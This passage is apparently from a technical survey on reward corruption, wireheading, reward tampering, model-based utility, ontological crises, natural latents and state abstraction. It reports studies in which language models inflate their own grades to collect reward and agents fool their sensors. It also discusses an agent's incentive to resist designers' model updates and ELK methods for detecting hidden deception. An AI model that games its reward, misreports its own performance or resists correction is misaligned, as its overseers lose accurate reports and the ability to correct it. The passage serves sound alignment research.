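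The second result bears on the induced function. Everitt and colleagues compare an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that uses observed reward only as evidence and maximizes expected true reward. They make the problem easier by assuming that at most two states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Even so, in some environments both agents lose $1 - 1/n$ per step in the long run, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt, so with a hundred such states they lose 0.99 out of a possible 1.

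The second agent fails because it cannot learn which states are corrupt. It settles on the state that looks best on the evidence, and that state may be corrupt. The door robot was better off because its model included the photograph. Everitt and colleagues allow for such cases. If the exact relation between observed and true reward is known, one can define an uncorrupted reward function, and their negative results do not apply.

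### What extra data and random choice recover

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state gives a falsely high reward, the agent therefore gets no evidence from other states to contradict it. Everitt and colleagues' remedy, decoupled feedback, lets the agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether standing in the shower is useful.

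In a small example, there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and each has a reward of 0 or 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent receives feedback in both states that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1. This feedback must be correct, because both states would have to be corrupt for it to be wrong. An ordinary agent receives feedback only about the state it is in. If it observes the same 0 and 1, three of the four possible reward functions remain open, because either state could be corrupt.

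Suppose at most $q$ states are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward function in a finite expected time if it can observe the reward of every state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states, where a majority vote is always right. Its average regret per step then falls to zero. Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations, given while the robot is in the laboratory, could meet this condition. They think stories could too, since they describe many situations and the agent can receive them almost anywhere. Watching a person act is less reliable, since it mostly reveals the value of states close to the current one.

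An agent with nothing but its own reward signal can still limit the damage by not insisting on the top score. A quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from all those with observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. With $q$ corrupt states out of $N$ and $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/N}$, its long-run regret per step is at most

$$1 - \Big(1 - \sqrt{q/N}\Big)^2.$$

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, this comes to about 0.06. The bound depends on good states being plentiful, as an experiment on a grid of 25 squares shows. One square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while one, two or four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9. The comparison agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates $Q^*$ from experience. The table gives average rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs, with $\delta = 0.8$ for the quantilising agent.

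| Goal squares | Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 |
| 1 | quantilising | 0.979 | 0.049 |
| 4 | Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| 4 | quantilising | 0.915 | 0.765 |

With four goal squares, the two agents were hard to tell apart from the first column of rewards alone. The quantilising agent's results also varied widely between runs, as expected of an agent that picks a square at random and stays on it.

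None of this applies to the delusion box, because in the model the agent always knows which state it is in and the corruption in a given state never changes. A delusion box can falsify information about the state as well as the reward, and the agent can reprogram the box at any time. Everitt and colleagues list both possibilities among their open questions.

### When utility over perceived states is adequate

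Sensors do not have to be accurate for a utility function over perceived states to work. Suppose the robot's camera shows a shut door with probability $\alpha$ when the door is shut and with a lower probability $\beta$ when it is open, and nothing the robot does can change either number. If a policy leaves the door shut with probability $p$, the probability of a "shut" image is

$$\beta + (\alpha - \beta)\,p.$$

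This increases linearly with $p$, so the best policy for the image is also the best policy for the door. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a push scores 0.72 and doing nothing scores 0.6. The camera is often wrong, but the robot can't exploit these errors. Hanging the photograph, however, raises both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, so the image no longer depends on the door.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, distinguish task-focused actions, which influence observations only through the physical state they bring about, from actions that influence the observation directly. Suppose one action of the second kind is always available and always yields an observed reward of 1, while every task-focused action yields at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. They prove that repeating the manipulation then has a higher value than taking a task-focused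 action first, for any discount factor $\gamma < 1$. The first option is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the second at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, a difference of at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$.

The lemma is sound, but which actions count as task-focused depends on what the physical state includes. The door robot's physical state includes whether the photograph is in place, so hanging the photograph affects the image only through the physical state and is task-focused by this definition. A safer condition refers to what the designer values: the probability of each perceived state must depend on whether the door is shut and on nothing else the robot can change.

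Utility over perceived states is still adequate when the robot can interfere with its camera, provided that the state map detects the interference and the designer assigns it the right utility, as with the perceived state "photograph up". The delusion box is a harder case because it can rewrite every observation, including any warning light. But it cannot rewrite the agent's record of its own actions, which include the program for the box. A state map can therefore detect the use of a box only if its input includes actions. The designer still has to know in advance which actions count as interference. One proposal for avoiding this requirement is to define utility over a learned model of the environment.

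### Experiments with trained agents

Africa and Ting tested their lemma on two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarized news articles in one sentence. In the first two conditions, the model graded each of its answers between 0 and 1. This grade was the reward in the first condition, while the reward in the second came from an external score. In the third condition, the model did not grade itself. Because the first two conditions used the same prompts, any difference between them must come from the link between grade and reward.

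The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. Without self-grading, both were about 0.20. Some of the gap was ordinary overconfidence: grades exceeded quality by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on the reward, and by 0.92 when they did. On film reviews, the excess was only about 0.20. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while it inflated its grades, so an agent may perform a task well and still inflate its grades. The test is easy to fail because the model writes its own score directly, without having to tamper with a sensor.

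In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), agents in a small grid world had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had three artificial needs, for new views, picking things up and opening doors, which grew over time. The agents received one reward for the task and another for relieving these needs. In some runs, they could also take an action that reset all three needs to zero. They learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20.

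The rewards did not favour the reset over the task, so the preference described in the lemma does not explain the agents' behaviour. An agent that never solves the task can collect at most 0.75 in total from relieving its needs, however often it resets them. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task, and every one had a route that solved the task and earned more. On the best routes, an agent would use the reset once or twice before going to the goal. The agents never learned these routes, and their choice of actions stayed close to random.

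A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), used a different reward for needs and found a similar collapse, from 20 of 20 runs solved to 4 of 20. Late in training, its agents chose the reset on 7.9% of steps, below the 14.3% expected from choosing among seven actions at random, so they were not resetting compulsively. The free reset seems to have spoiled the signal they needed to learn the task. In Metoyer's experiments, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored learning in every run, while with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

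## Utility over the states of a learned model

A robot that learns how its surroundings work builds a model containing variables, such as whether the door is shut. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes defining utility over such variables instead of over observations. The agent is often uncertain about their values, just as it is about physical states. If its model covers the ways a camera can mislead, the agent cannot set them at will by changing what its camera shows.

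### From history to model to utility

The calculation has two steps. In the first, the agent looks for the model that best explains its history $h$. Each candidate $q$ is a program that takes in the agent's actions and produces observations, partly at random. The agent picks

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q \; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q), \qquad \rho(q) = 2^{-|q|},$$

where $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that the program produces the observations in $h$, and $|q|$ is the program's length in bits. A longer program has to predict better to make up for its length. Suppose a sensor has delivered 80 ones and 20 zeros. A program that outputs a one with probability 0.8 gives this record a probability about $2^{27.8}$ times as high as a fair coin does, so it beats the fair coin if it is at most 27 bits longer.

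The second step assigns the utility. Write $q$ for the chosen model $\lambda(h)$ and $z$ for a history of its internal states, which the agent's own history usually does not settle. The designer's function $u_q(h,z)$ scores the pair, and the agent averages over everything it cannot see:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

A utility function over the states of a learned model is the induced function $\tilde U$ with model states in place of physical states. It depends on actions as well as observations because the agent learns the model from both.

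The designer has to write the utility function before anyone knows what the model will look like. Hibbard therefore has the designer supply a specification, such as a description, a name or a set of photographs, and a procedure that searches the finished model for a variable that fits. If the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent must find John Smith in its model and then find the variable for his health. The agent follows a separate training utility that makes it explore and learn until some step $M$, and then switches to the utility its designer wants.

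### An agent that loses by blinding itself

Hibbard's first example has an environment with three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$:

$$s_t = \begin{cases} r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.99\\ \text{the opposite} & \text{with probability } 0.01\end{cases} \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

The expression $a \oplus b$ is true when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true. The agent has one sensor for $s$ and one for $v$, but none for $r$. It can turn on a switch that makes both sensors show values the agent chooses, which is a simple form of delusion box. Nothing the agent does affects $s$, $r$ or $v$. At each step the agent makes a guess, and its utility is 1 if the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise.

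The agent first has to discover that $r$ exists. With the switch off, the sensors usually run through a cycle of seven readings. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so something else must store the position in the cycle. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes as if it had not been interrupted, so the sensors do not store the position. Hibbard wrote a program that tried all 1,458 variants of the shortest kind of rule that could produce the cycle. Only the true rule fitted, and it appeared twice because its two inputs can be written in either order. He argues that a long enough training period makes the agent very likely to learn this model, although a run of coincidences could still mislead it.

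The learned model's only unobserved variable is $r$, so the specification picks out $r$. While the agent watches $s$, it guesses $r$ perfectly, because $r$ is the value $s$ had one step earlier. If the agent then turns the switch on and leaves it on, its first guess is still right, because it has just seen $s$. After that, it must work out $s$ from the rule, and it no longer notices when $s$ takes the opposite of the value the rule gives. Two such slips cancel, so a guess affected by $m$ possible slips is right with probability $(1 + 0.98^m)/2$, where $m$ grows by four every seven steps.

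| Steps since the switch went on | Possible slips $m$ | Probability of a right guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.961 |
| 36 | 20 | 0.834 |
| 71 | 40 | 0.723 |
| 176 | 100 | 0.566 |

Having the switch on for even one step lowers the agent's expected utility at the next step by 0.01. A false reading does not change $r$, so the agent gains nothing to offset this loss and leaves the switch off. More generally, an agent like this gains when its history determines the values of the variables it is scored on, which requires it to keep observing.

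The second example is closer to the door robot because the agent can see the variable that matters. The variable $s$ keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, and the agent scores 1 whenever it has predicted the next value correctly. With a working sensor, it is certain of three values in four and has an even chance of predicting the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it permanently overrides its sensor, it averages 0.5. If the designer had defined utility over the sensor reading, the agent could have scored 1 at every step by writing the reading itself. The learned model separates $s$ from the reading because the reading goes back to its old value after a brief override.

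Hibbard proves that an agent that can rewrite its own code won't replace this utility function with one that is easier to satisfy, because it judges the replacement by its present utility function. The proof assumes that the agent changes its code only for a strict improvement and that the environment can neither read nor alter the code.

### Where the two steps fail

The agent has a reason to keep observing only because the environment is random. If the probability of 0.99 were 1, every entry in the last column of the table would be 1. Once the agent had learned the model, it could predict $r$ forever with its sensors off. It would then be indifferent to turning on the switch, so any small advantage, such as saving power, would lead it to do so.

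A specification can also match nothing in the learned model, or several things at once. Hibbard accepts that his method cannot work for a designer who knows nothing about the environment. For agents in the physical world, he expects designers to know enough to write specifications that match their intended targets. He also notes that he gives two examples and no proof for a broad class of agents.

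The preference for short programs creates a further difficulty for the door robot. Suppose it hangs the photograph during training and never takes it down. One model has two variables, "door shut" and "photograph up". Another has only "door shut", which becomes permanently true when the robot hangs the photograph. Both predict the same images, so the first step selects the one-variable model because it is shorter. The specification "the door is shut" then matches a variable that the photograph makes true, and the robot again prefers the photograph. To tell the two models apart, it would need to take the photograph down or check the door in some other way. Hibbard's agents had this kind of experience because they could turn their switch off.

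### Tampering with the input to a reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analyses this incentive with causal diagrams. It distinguishes a reward function, the code that turns information into a number, from the function's input. An agent tampers with the input if it changes the relation between the task-relevant facts and the observation that reaches the reward function, beyond the range its designers intended. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but this is normal use. A self-driving car has tampered with its input if it finds a GPS receiver bug that makes it appear to be at its destination and then stops driving.

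In such a diagram, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly influences. An agent can have an incentive to change a variable for the sake of reward only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to its reward. Input tampering has such a path:

$$A_1 \rightarrow \Theta^O_2 \rightarrow O_2 \rightarrow R_2$$

The action $A_1$ affects the condition of the sensors, $\Theta^O_2$, which affects the observation $O_2$ and through it the reward $R_2$. This path makes an incentive to tamper with the sensors possible but does not prove that there is one. Without such a path, there could be no incentive. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent also has a reason not to fake the images, because it needs accurate ones to act well. It loses this reason if the reward function has a separate camera.

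Besides rewards over whole histories, the paper considers computing the reward from the agent's belief state, a remedy it credits to Hibbard. The reward function then has to interpret the beliefs, and their encoding may change. Suppose the door robot stores the pair (0.9, 0.1), where the first number is the probability that the door is shut. After further training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still uses the first number would then reward the robot for an open door.

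Whether the agent resists such changes depends on how it plans. If it scores the future with today's model but expects to choose its later actions with tomorrow's, it has a reason to prevent changes to the model, including improvements by its designers. An agent that plans as though it will always use today's model has no such reason, because no path of arrows runs through the later model. This result holds only if the reward function is fixed and the model has no direct effect on the rest of the world.

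Belief-based reward solves the problem only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent could seek out beliefs that the reward function misreads. The beliefs must also contain the relevant fact. For a model trained to predict observations, keeping track of the door is useful only if some possible future observation depends on it, and none does if the door robot's photograph can never come down. In the example where an agent sticks pictures of diamonds onto its lens, the view can come back because a fifth picture makes all of them fall off, so representing the real diamonds helps the agent's model predict future observations.

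### Rewards that an experiment can reveal

Vanessa Kosoy makes this last condition precise in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. She starts with an agent that has two actions and always receives the same blank observation. One action leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent can never find out which is which. If the starting state is worth 1/2 and the discount factor is 0.99, an agent that knew which action was better would collect a discounted total of 99.5. An agent that thinks both possibilities equally likely can expect only 50, whatever it does.

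The induced function does not reflect this loss. The expected reward is 1/2 at every step under every policy, so the agent's policy is optimal by that measure.

According to Kosoy, the problem is that the two states are only labels, with different rewards even though no experiment could tell them apart. She therefore defines a state by its observable consequences. An instrumental state gives the probability of every future observation after every course of action, so two situations with the same probabilities are the same state. A reward function over instrumental states must be continuous, and it must give an equal mixture of two states the average of their rewards. Otherwise, the mixture's reward would differ from the expected reward of a fair coin toss between the two states, even though no observation could distinguish the mixture from the coin toss.

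Her main theorem is that for every such reward function, the agent can carry out an experiment from its present state that is certain to end and whose average result equals the reward. Conversely, any experiment that is certain to end and has bounded results defines such a reward function.

In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent wants there to be paperclips inside a closed box. Levers on the outside control machinery that shapes scrap metal, while mice run around inside and spoil the work. The agent can open a shutter and look, but this makes the machinery move wildly and ruins the metal. So it must look occasionally to learn what the levers do, and otherwise keep the shutter closed and make paperclips it can't see. The door robot is better off, since removing its photograph takes time but doesn't damage the door.

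Kosoy proves a bound on regret for agents that see which state they are in but do not know what it is worth. For example, a robot may have to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. Her algorithm alternates between periods of ordinary action and periods in which it runs the experiment. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average regret per step falls at least as fast as a constant times

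$$\sqrt[3]{(1-\gamma)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

This expression shrinks by a factor of about 3.7 as $\gamma$ increases from 0.99 to 0.9999. The proof needs finitely many states, experiments of limited expected length, and an environment without irreversible mistakes.

With this approach, nobody has to match a specification to a variable. Any model of the environment predicts observations, so each of its states corresponds to an instrumental state and already has a reward. However, the reward cannot depend on anything without observable consequences for the agent. Kosoy gives the example of a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot receives the same "dead" observation forever after it is destroyed, everything after that point is one instrumental state, with the same reward whether or not the person survives. The robot therefore has no reason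 to sacrifice itself.

### Carrying a utility function over to a new model

Matching a specification to a variable once may not be enough, because the agent may later adopt a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that understands classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its utility function refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the utility function no longer refers to anything in the model. He calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things that exist according to a model.

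De Blanc's solution is to translate the utility function. Let $\phi_{ij}$ be the probability that state $j$ of the new model corresponds to state $i$ of the old one. (This $\phi$ connects two models, whereas a state map applies to histories.) The new utilities are averages of the old:

$$U_{\text{new}}(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\, U_{\text{old}}(i)$$

To find $\phi$, he also introduces a map back from the old model to the new one, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse. For each action $x$, let $T^x_0$ and $T^x_1$ be the tables of transition probabilities in the old and new models, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be the tables that give the probability of each observation in each state. The two maps should make these approximations as close as possible:

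$$T^x_1 \approx \phi^{-1}\, T^x_0\, \phi, \qquad A_1 \approx A_0\, \phi$$

De Blanc translates states between the agent's old and new models with two maps, which should meet two conditions. First, the agent should be able to predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, predicting there, and translating the result back. Second, a state and its translation should produce similar observations. The same conditions apply with the models exchanged, so that each model can simulate the other, an idea de Blanc takes from bisimulation. A computer search adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch.

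He tried this on a corridor. An agent believes that the corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can tell the left end, the right end and the middle squares apart, but the middle squares all look the same. Then it learns that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, the search produced these correspondences:

| New square | Corresponds to old square | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
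|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent still heads for the right end, which is what de Blanc thinks it should do. This goal is easy to translate because the right end looks different from every other square. The last column applies the same map to a harder goal, the third of the four squares. The agent would now go to the fourth of the five. This is defensible because both squares are next to the right end, but the third of the five would be an equally defensible choice, since it is as far from the left end as the original goal was. Neither model contains the designer's reason for choosing the third of the four squares.

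De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and his search got stuck in several inferior solutions. Two mixtures of states that predict exactly the same observations should also have the same expected reward. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy sees no reason why de Blanc's translation would preserve this equality.

### Values as variables in a person's model

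The old model may also belong to a person. In the online post *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that people's values are functions of latent variables, which a person infers rather than observes directly. People care about trees, cars and other people, not about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about how these things really are. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even though they will never find out.

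Suppose an AI system tries to learn a person's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world a genocide is taking place, but none of the pictures shows it, so the person ranks that world as high as the others. In another, the news has reported the killings and the person ranks it low. The system may infer that people want such killings kept out of the news. It has learned to optimize the person's estimate of the world, much as the door robot optimizes what its camera records.

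The system should therefore aim at the variable itself, not the person's estimate of it. But the variable is part of the person's model and may have no counterpart outside that model. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and not merely to believe that they are. If ghosts don't exist, nothing in the world determines whether they are happy. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as finding which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and saying what "correspond" means.

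An AI system that adopts the person's model gets the variables it needs, but its predictions will be as poor as the person's. If it uses its own, better model, the person's values may be undefined in that model. Asking people to rank actions instead of pictures helps little, because they would have to predict the effects of each action with the same limited model. Watching what they do is not enough either, since people act on their estimates. An observer also cannot learn anything from a person's choices about how much they value the happiness of people they cannot affect.

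Wentworth's position is mostly compatible with Kosoy's requirement that every reward be open to an experiment. In one of Kosoy's examples, Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to prevent malaria in Africa. She never sees the result, but it has observable consequences and someone could check it. The same is true of most of the things Wentworth lists. No one could check the happiness of ghosts or anything permanently beyond an agent's reach. A designer has to either leave such values out or keep a model in which they make sense.

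Wentworth concedes that some variables in one model have no counterpart in another, but thinks that "tree" has one. A system with a very different model could still notice that looking at one tree gives it information about other trees.

### Latent variables that two models must share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this remark about trees into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model with its own latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. They make the same predictions about two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice wants to know when her variable is certain to be a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out hers. The answer involves two conditions on her variable:

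- Mediation: once one knows $\Lambda^A$, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$, and vice versa.
- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone is enough to determine $\Lambda^A$, and so is $X_2$ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. One example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container at equilibrium. We can determine the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed motion in one portion gives almost no information about the motion in a distant one.

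The theorem assumes that both agents' variables satisfy mediation. Alice then has her guarantee exactly when her variable also satisfies redundancy. Suppose first that it does, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine her variable. Bob's variable mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so it determines everything they have in common, including Alice's variable. Conversely, suppose Alice has her guarantee. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, since each trivially mediates. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$, which is the redundancy condition.

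The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes the median, and flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always reveals the first median, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first median.

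"The door is shut" can be a natural latent for the door robot. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two batches of images of a door that stays still throughout, with independent noise in each image. One image per batch is not enough if the camera is poor. With the unreliable camera from the University of Chicago exercise, a single report leaves 0.875 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. With a hundred images per batch, either batch determines almost completely whether the door is shut, so redundancy holds to a good approximation.

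This theorem does not fully solve the pointers problem, for three reasons. First, natural latents do not always exist. An exact one requires some fact that can be determined from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ must be independent given that fact. Second, Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about both sets of observations, so for a person and a more capable AI system, the theorem covers only the parts of the world that they predict identically. Third, the theorem proves that a translation exists but does not provide a way to find it, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge.

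A variable can also be shared without being the one the designer wants. If the photograph is in front of the camera throughout both batches, all the images share the fact that the camera shows a shut door. That variable passes both tests, while the state of the real door fails redundancy because neither batch reveals it. A designer who looked for natural latents in these images would find what the camera shows, and would need other observations to find the state of the real door.

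### Reading a model's states when cameras can be fooled

Even when an agent's model contains the right variable, the designer still has to find it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) addresses this problem. In its set-up, as described in the online entry *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a model learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras. The model may then represent the tampering even though no image shows it. The problem is how to train the model to report such facts.

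For the door robot, one would train a "reporter", a program that takes the model's internal state and answers "Is the door shut?" Training requires examples with correct answers, which people can supply only for cases they can judge. A reporter that reads the model's variable for the door would fit these examples, but one that works out what a person watching the camera would conclude would fit them equally well. The two agree whenever the camera is reliable but disagree once the photograph is up, which is when the designer needs the answer. Everitt and colleagues used a similar pairing to prove their "no free lunch" theorem.

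Additional sensors can help. For example, a contact switch in the door frame supplies correct answers even when the photograph misleads people, which exposes the second reporter's mistakes. But if the robot learns to hold down the switch as well, the two reporters could again agree on every example while one of them is wrong about the door.

The internal state of a trained neural network is a long list of unlabeled numbers, so a variable such as "door shut" may be spread over many of them. Wizwand's leaderboard *Latent Knowledge Elicitation on Deceptive Alignment Benchmark (DAB) 400 scenarios* (2026) ranks methods for recovering hidden facts from two fairly small language models. In its April 2026 entries, MechELK has an accuracy of 81.2% on Llama-8B and 79.6% on Mistral-7B. Direct probing, which usually means training a simple classifier on a network's internal numbers, has 62.1% and 60.8%.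 Four other methods lie between 65.9% and 70.2%.

With 400 scenarios, chance could easily move each figure by two percentage points, so MechELK's lead of about eleven points is probably more than luck. But Wizwand is an aggregator, and its leaderboard does not give the accuracy of pure guessing. Even if the figures are right, the best method is wrong in nearly one case in five. A planning program that searches many possible actions would tend to find those cases, because an action that makes the reporter output "shut" while the door is open scores as well as one that shuts the door.

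## Which situations can be merged without loss

An agent may not need to distinguish all the states it can tell apart. Merging states is lossless if the agent still ends up with a policy as good as the best one it could have found with every state kept separate. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an agent can learn a good policy only if the merged states can represent it, and that even then the agent may fail to learn it.

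Suppose a robot moves on a short track that leads to a door. The robot can be at the door, near it or far from it, and a lamp beside the track can be on or off, which makes six states. At each step the robot tries to go forward or back. It moves one position in that direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is, and it can't go past either end of the track. The lamp keeps its setting with probability 0.9 at each step, regardless of what the robot does. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it begins at the door and 0 for every other step. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy is always to go forward. The optimal values are 10 at the door, 8.78 near it and 7.71 far from it, whether the lamp is on or off.

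### Five conditions for merging states

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts earlier proposals into five classes of state map. Each class allows a map to put two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same cell only if they meet a certain condition. The table lists the classes from the strictest condition, which gives the finest cells, to the loosest. $P(c \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to any state in cell $c$.

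| What the map preserves | Condition on $s_1$ and $s_2$ | Does planning stay optimal? | Does Q-learning stay optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model | $R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)$ and $P(c \mid s_1,a)=P(c \mid s_2,a)$ for all $a$ and $c$ | yes | yes |
| the value of every policy | $Q^\pi(s_1,a)=Q^\pi(s_2,a)$ for all $a$ and $\pi$ | yes | yes |
| the optimal Q-values | $Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)$ for all $a$ | yes | yes |
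| the optimal action and its value | $\arg\max_a Q^*(s_1,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s_2,a)$ and $V^*(s_1)=V^*(s_2)$ | yes | yes, but its estimates may never settle |
| the optimal action | $\pi^*(s_1)=\pi^*(s_2)$ | not always | not always |

Li and colleagues proved that a map that meets one of these conditions also meets every looser one. In the second row, $\pi$ should range only over policies that act the same way in every state of a cell. The condition is usually stated for every policy, but then the ordering fails, because two states with matching models can lead to different members of one cell, and a policy that acts differently in those members gives the two states different values.

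Each step down the table allows new merges. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.9 immediately and another gives a reward of 1 one step later, whatever the agent does, with no further reward in either case. At $\gamma = 0.9$, both have value 0.9 under every policy, so a map that preserves the value of every policy can merge them, although their models differ. If two states differ only in what happens after a later mistake, they have the same optimal Q-values. If they differ only in how much an immediate mistake reduces the return, they still share an optimal action and its value. On the track, the near and far states share only the optimal action.

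Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, show how much the choice of condition can matter. Their agent moves around a small grid, and its state also includes a colour and a counter, each with $d$ possible values. Two of its actions never help: one raises the counter, with a penalty of 1, and the other raises the colour, with a penalty that grows with the current colour. A map that preserves the optimal Q-values can drop the counter but has to keep the colour, because the colour affects the Q-value of the action that raises it. A map that preserves only the optimal action and its value can drop both. With $d = 100$, each position in the grid accounts for 10,000 states without merging, 100 with the first map and one with the second.

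These conditions apply to finding the best policy, and other tasks have their own conditions. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) studies how to estimate how well a given policy would perform, using data from a different policy. It derives some of its conditions from a decision process that runs backwards in time.

### Planning and learning over cells

To plan over cells, an agent needs a reward and transition probabilities for each cell. The usual method gives every state in a cell a weight $w(s)$, with weights that add up to 1 within the cell, and takes averages:

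$$\bar R(c,a) = \sum_{s \in c} w(s)\,R(s,a), \qquad \bar P(c' \mid c,a) = \sum_{s \in c} w(s)\,P(c' \mid s,a)$$

If the map preserves the model, all the states in a cell have the same numbers and the weights make no difference. With the looser conditions, different weights give different merged models. The best policy nevertheless survives as long as $V^*$ is the same throughout each cell and one action is optimal throughout it. To see why, give each cell $c$ the value $V^*(c)$ that its states share. In the merged model, action $a$ is then worth

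$$\bar R(c,a) + \gamma \sum_{c'} \bar P(c' \mid c,a)\,V^*(c') = \sum_{s \in c} w(s)\,Q^*(s,a) \;\le\; V^*(c)$$

The two sides are equal for the optimal action, so $V^*$ also solves the merged problem, and a planner that works with cells finds a policy that is optimal for the original states. This argument covers the first four rows of the table but not the fifth, because states that share only an optimal action can have different values.

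*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives an example in which merging states that share an optimal action makes the agent lose reward. The agent starts in one of two states that work alike, and it can go left or right. Going left earns 0 and leads to state A, where either action earns 3 and ends the task. Going right earns 1 and leads to state B, where right earns 1, left earns 0, and either action ends the task. Without discounting, the agent can get a total of 3 by going left first and 2 by going right first. Right is an optimal action in both A and B, so a map that preserves only the optimal action may merge them. Both first moves then lead to the same merged state, and going right earns 1 more than going left. The agent therefore goes right first and gets 2.

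This problem is more extreme for the robot on the track. Forward is optimal in all six states, so a map that preserves only the optimal action can put them all in one cell. Forward and back then have the same reward and the same next cell, so a planner ranks them equally.

*Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (2024) proposes also preserving how much the agent loses by choosing the wrong action. This gives a learning algorithm more information than the optimal action alone, but the paper warns that planning over the resulting cells may still miss the best policy. For example, if going left in state A gave a reward of 2 instead of 3, the agent would lose 1 by choosing the wrong action in either A or B. A map could then merge A and B under this condition too, and the agent would again go right first.

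Q-learning estimates the values of actions in merged states without building a merged model. After each step, it moves its estimate $Q(\phi(s_t),a_t)$ part of the way towards $r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(\phi(s_{t+1}),a)$. If the map $\phi$ preserves the optimal Q-values, the estimates converge to those values, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and makes smaller and smaller adjustments. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) relies on this theorem for a robot that puts disks on pegs. The system ran out of memory without merging.

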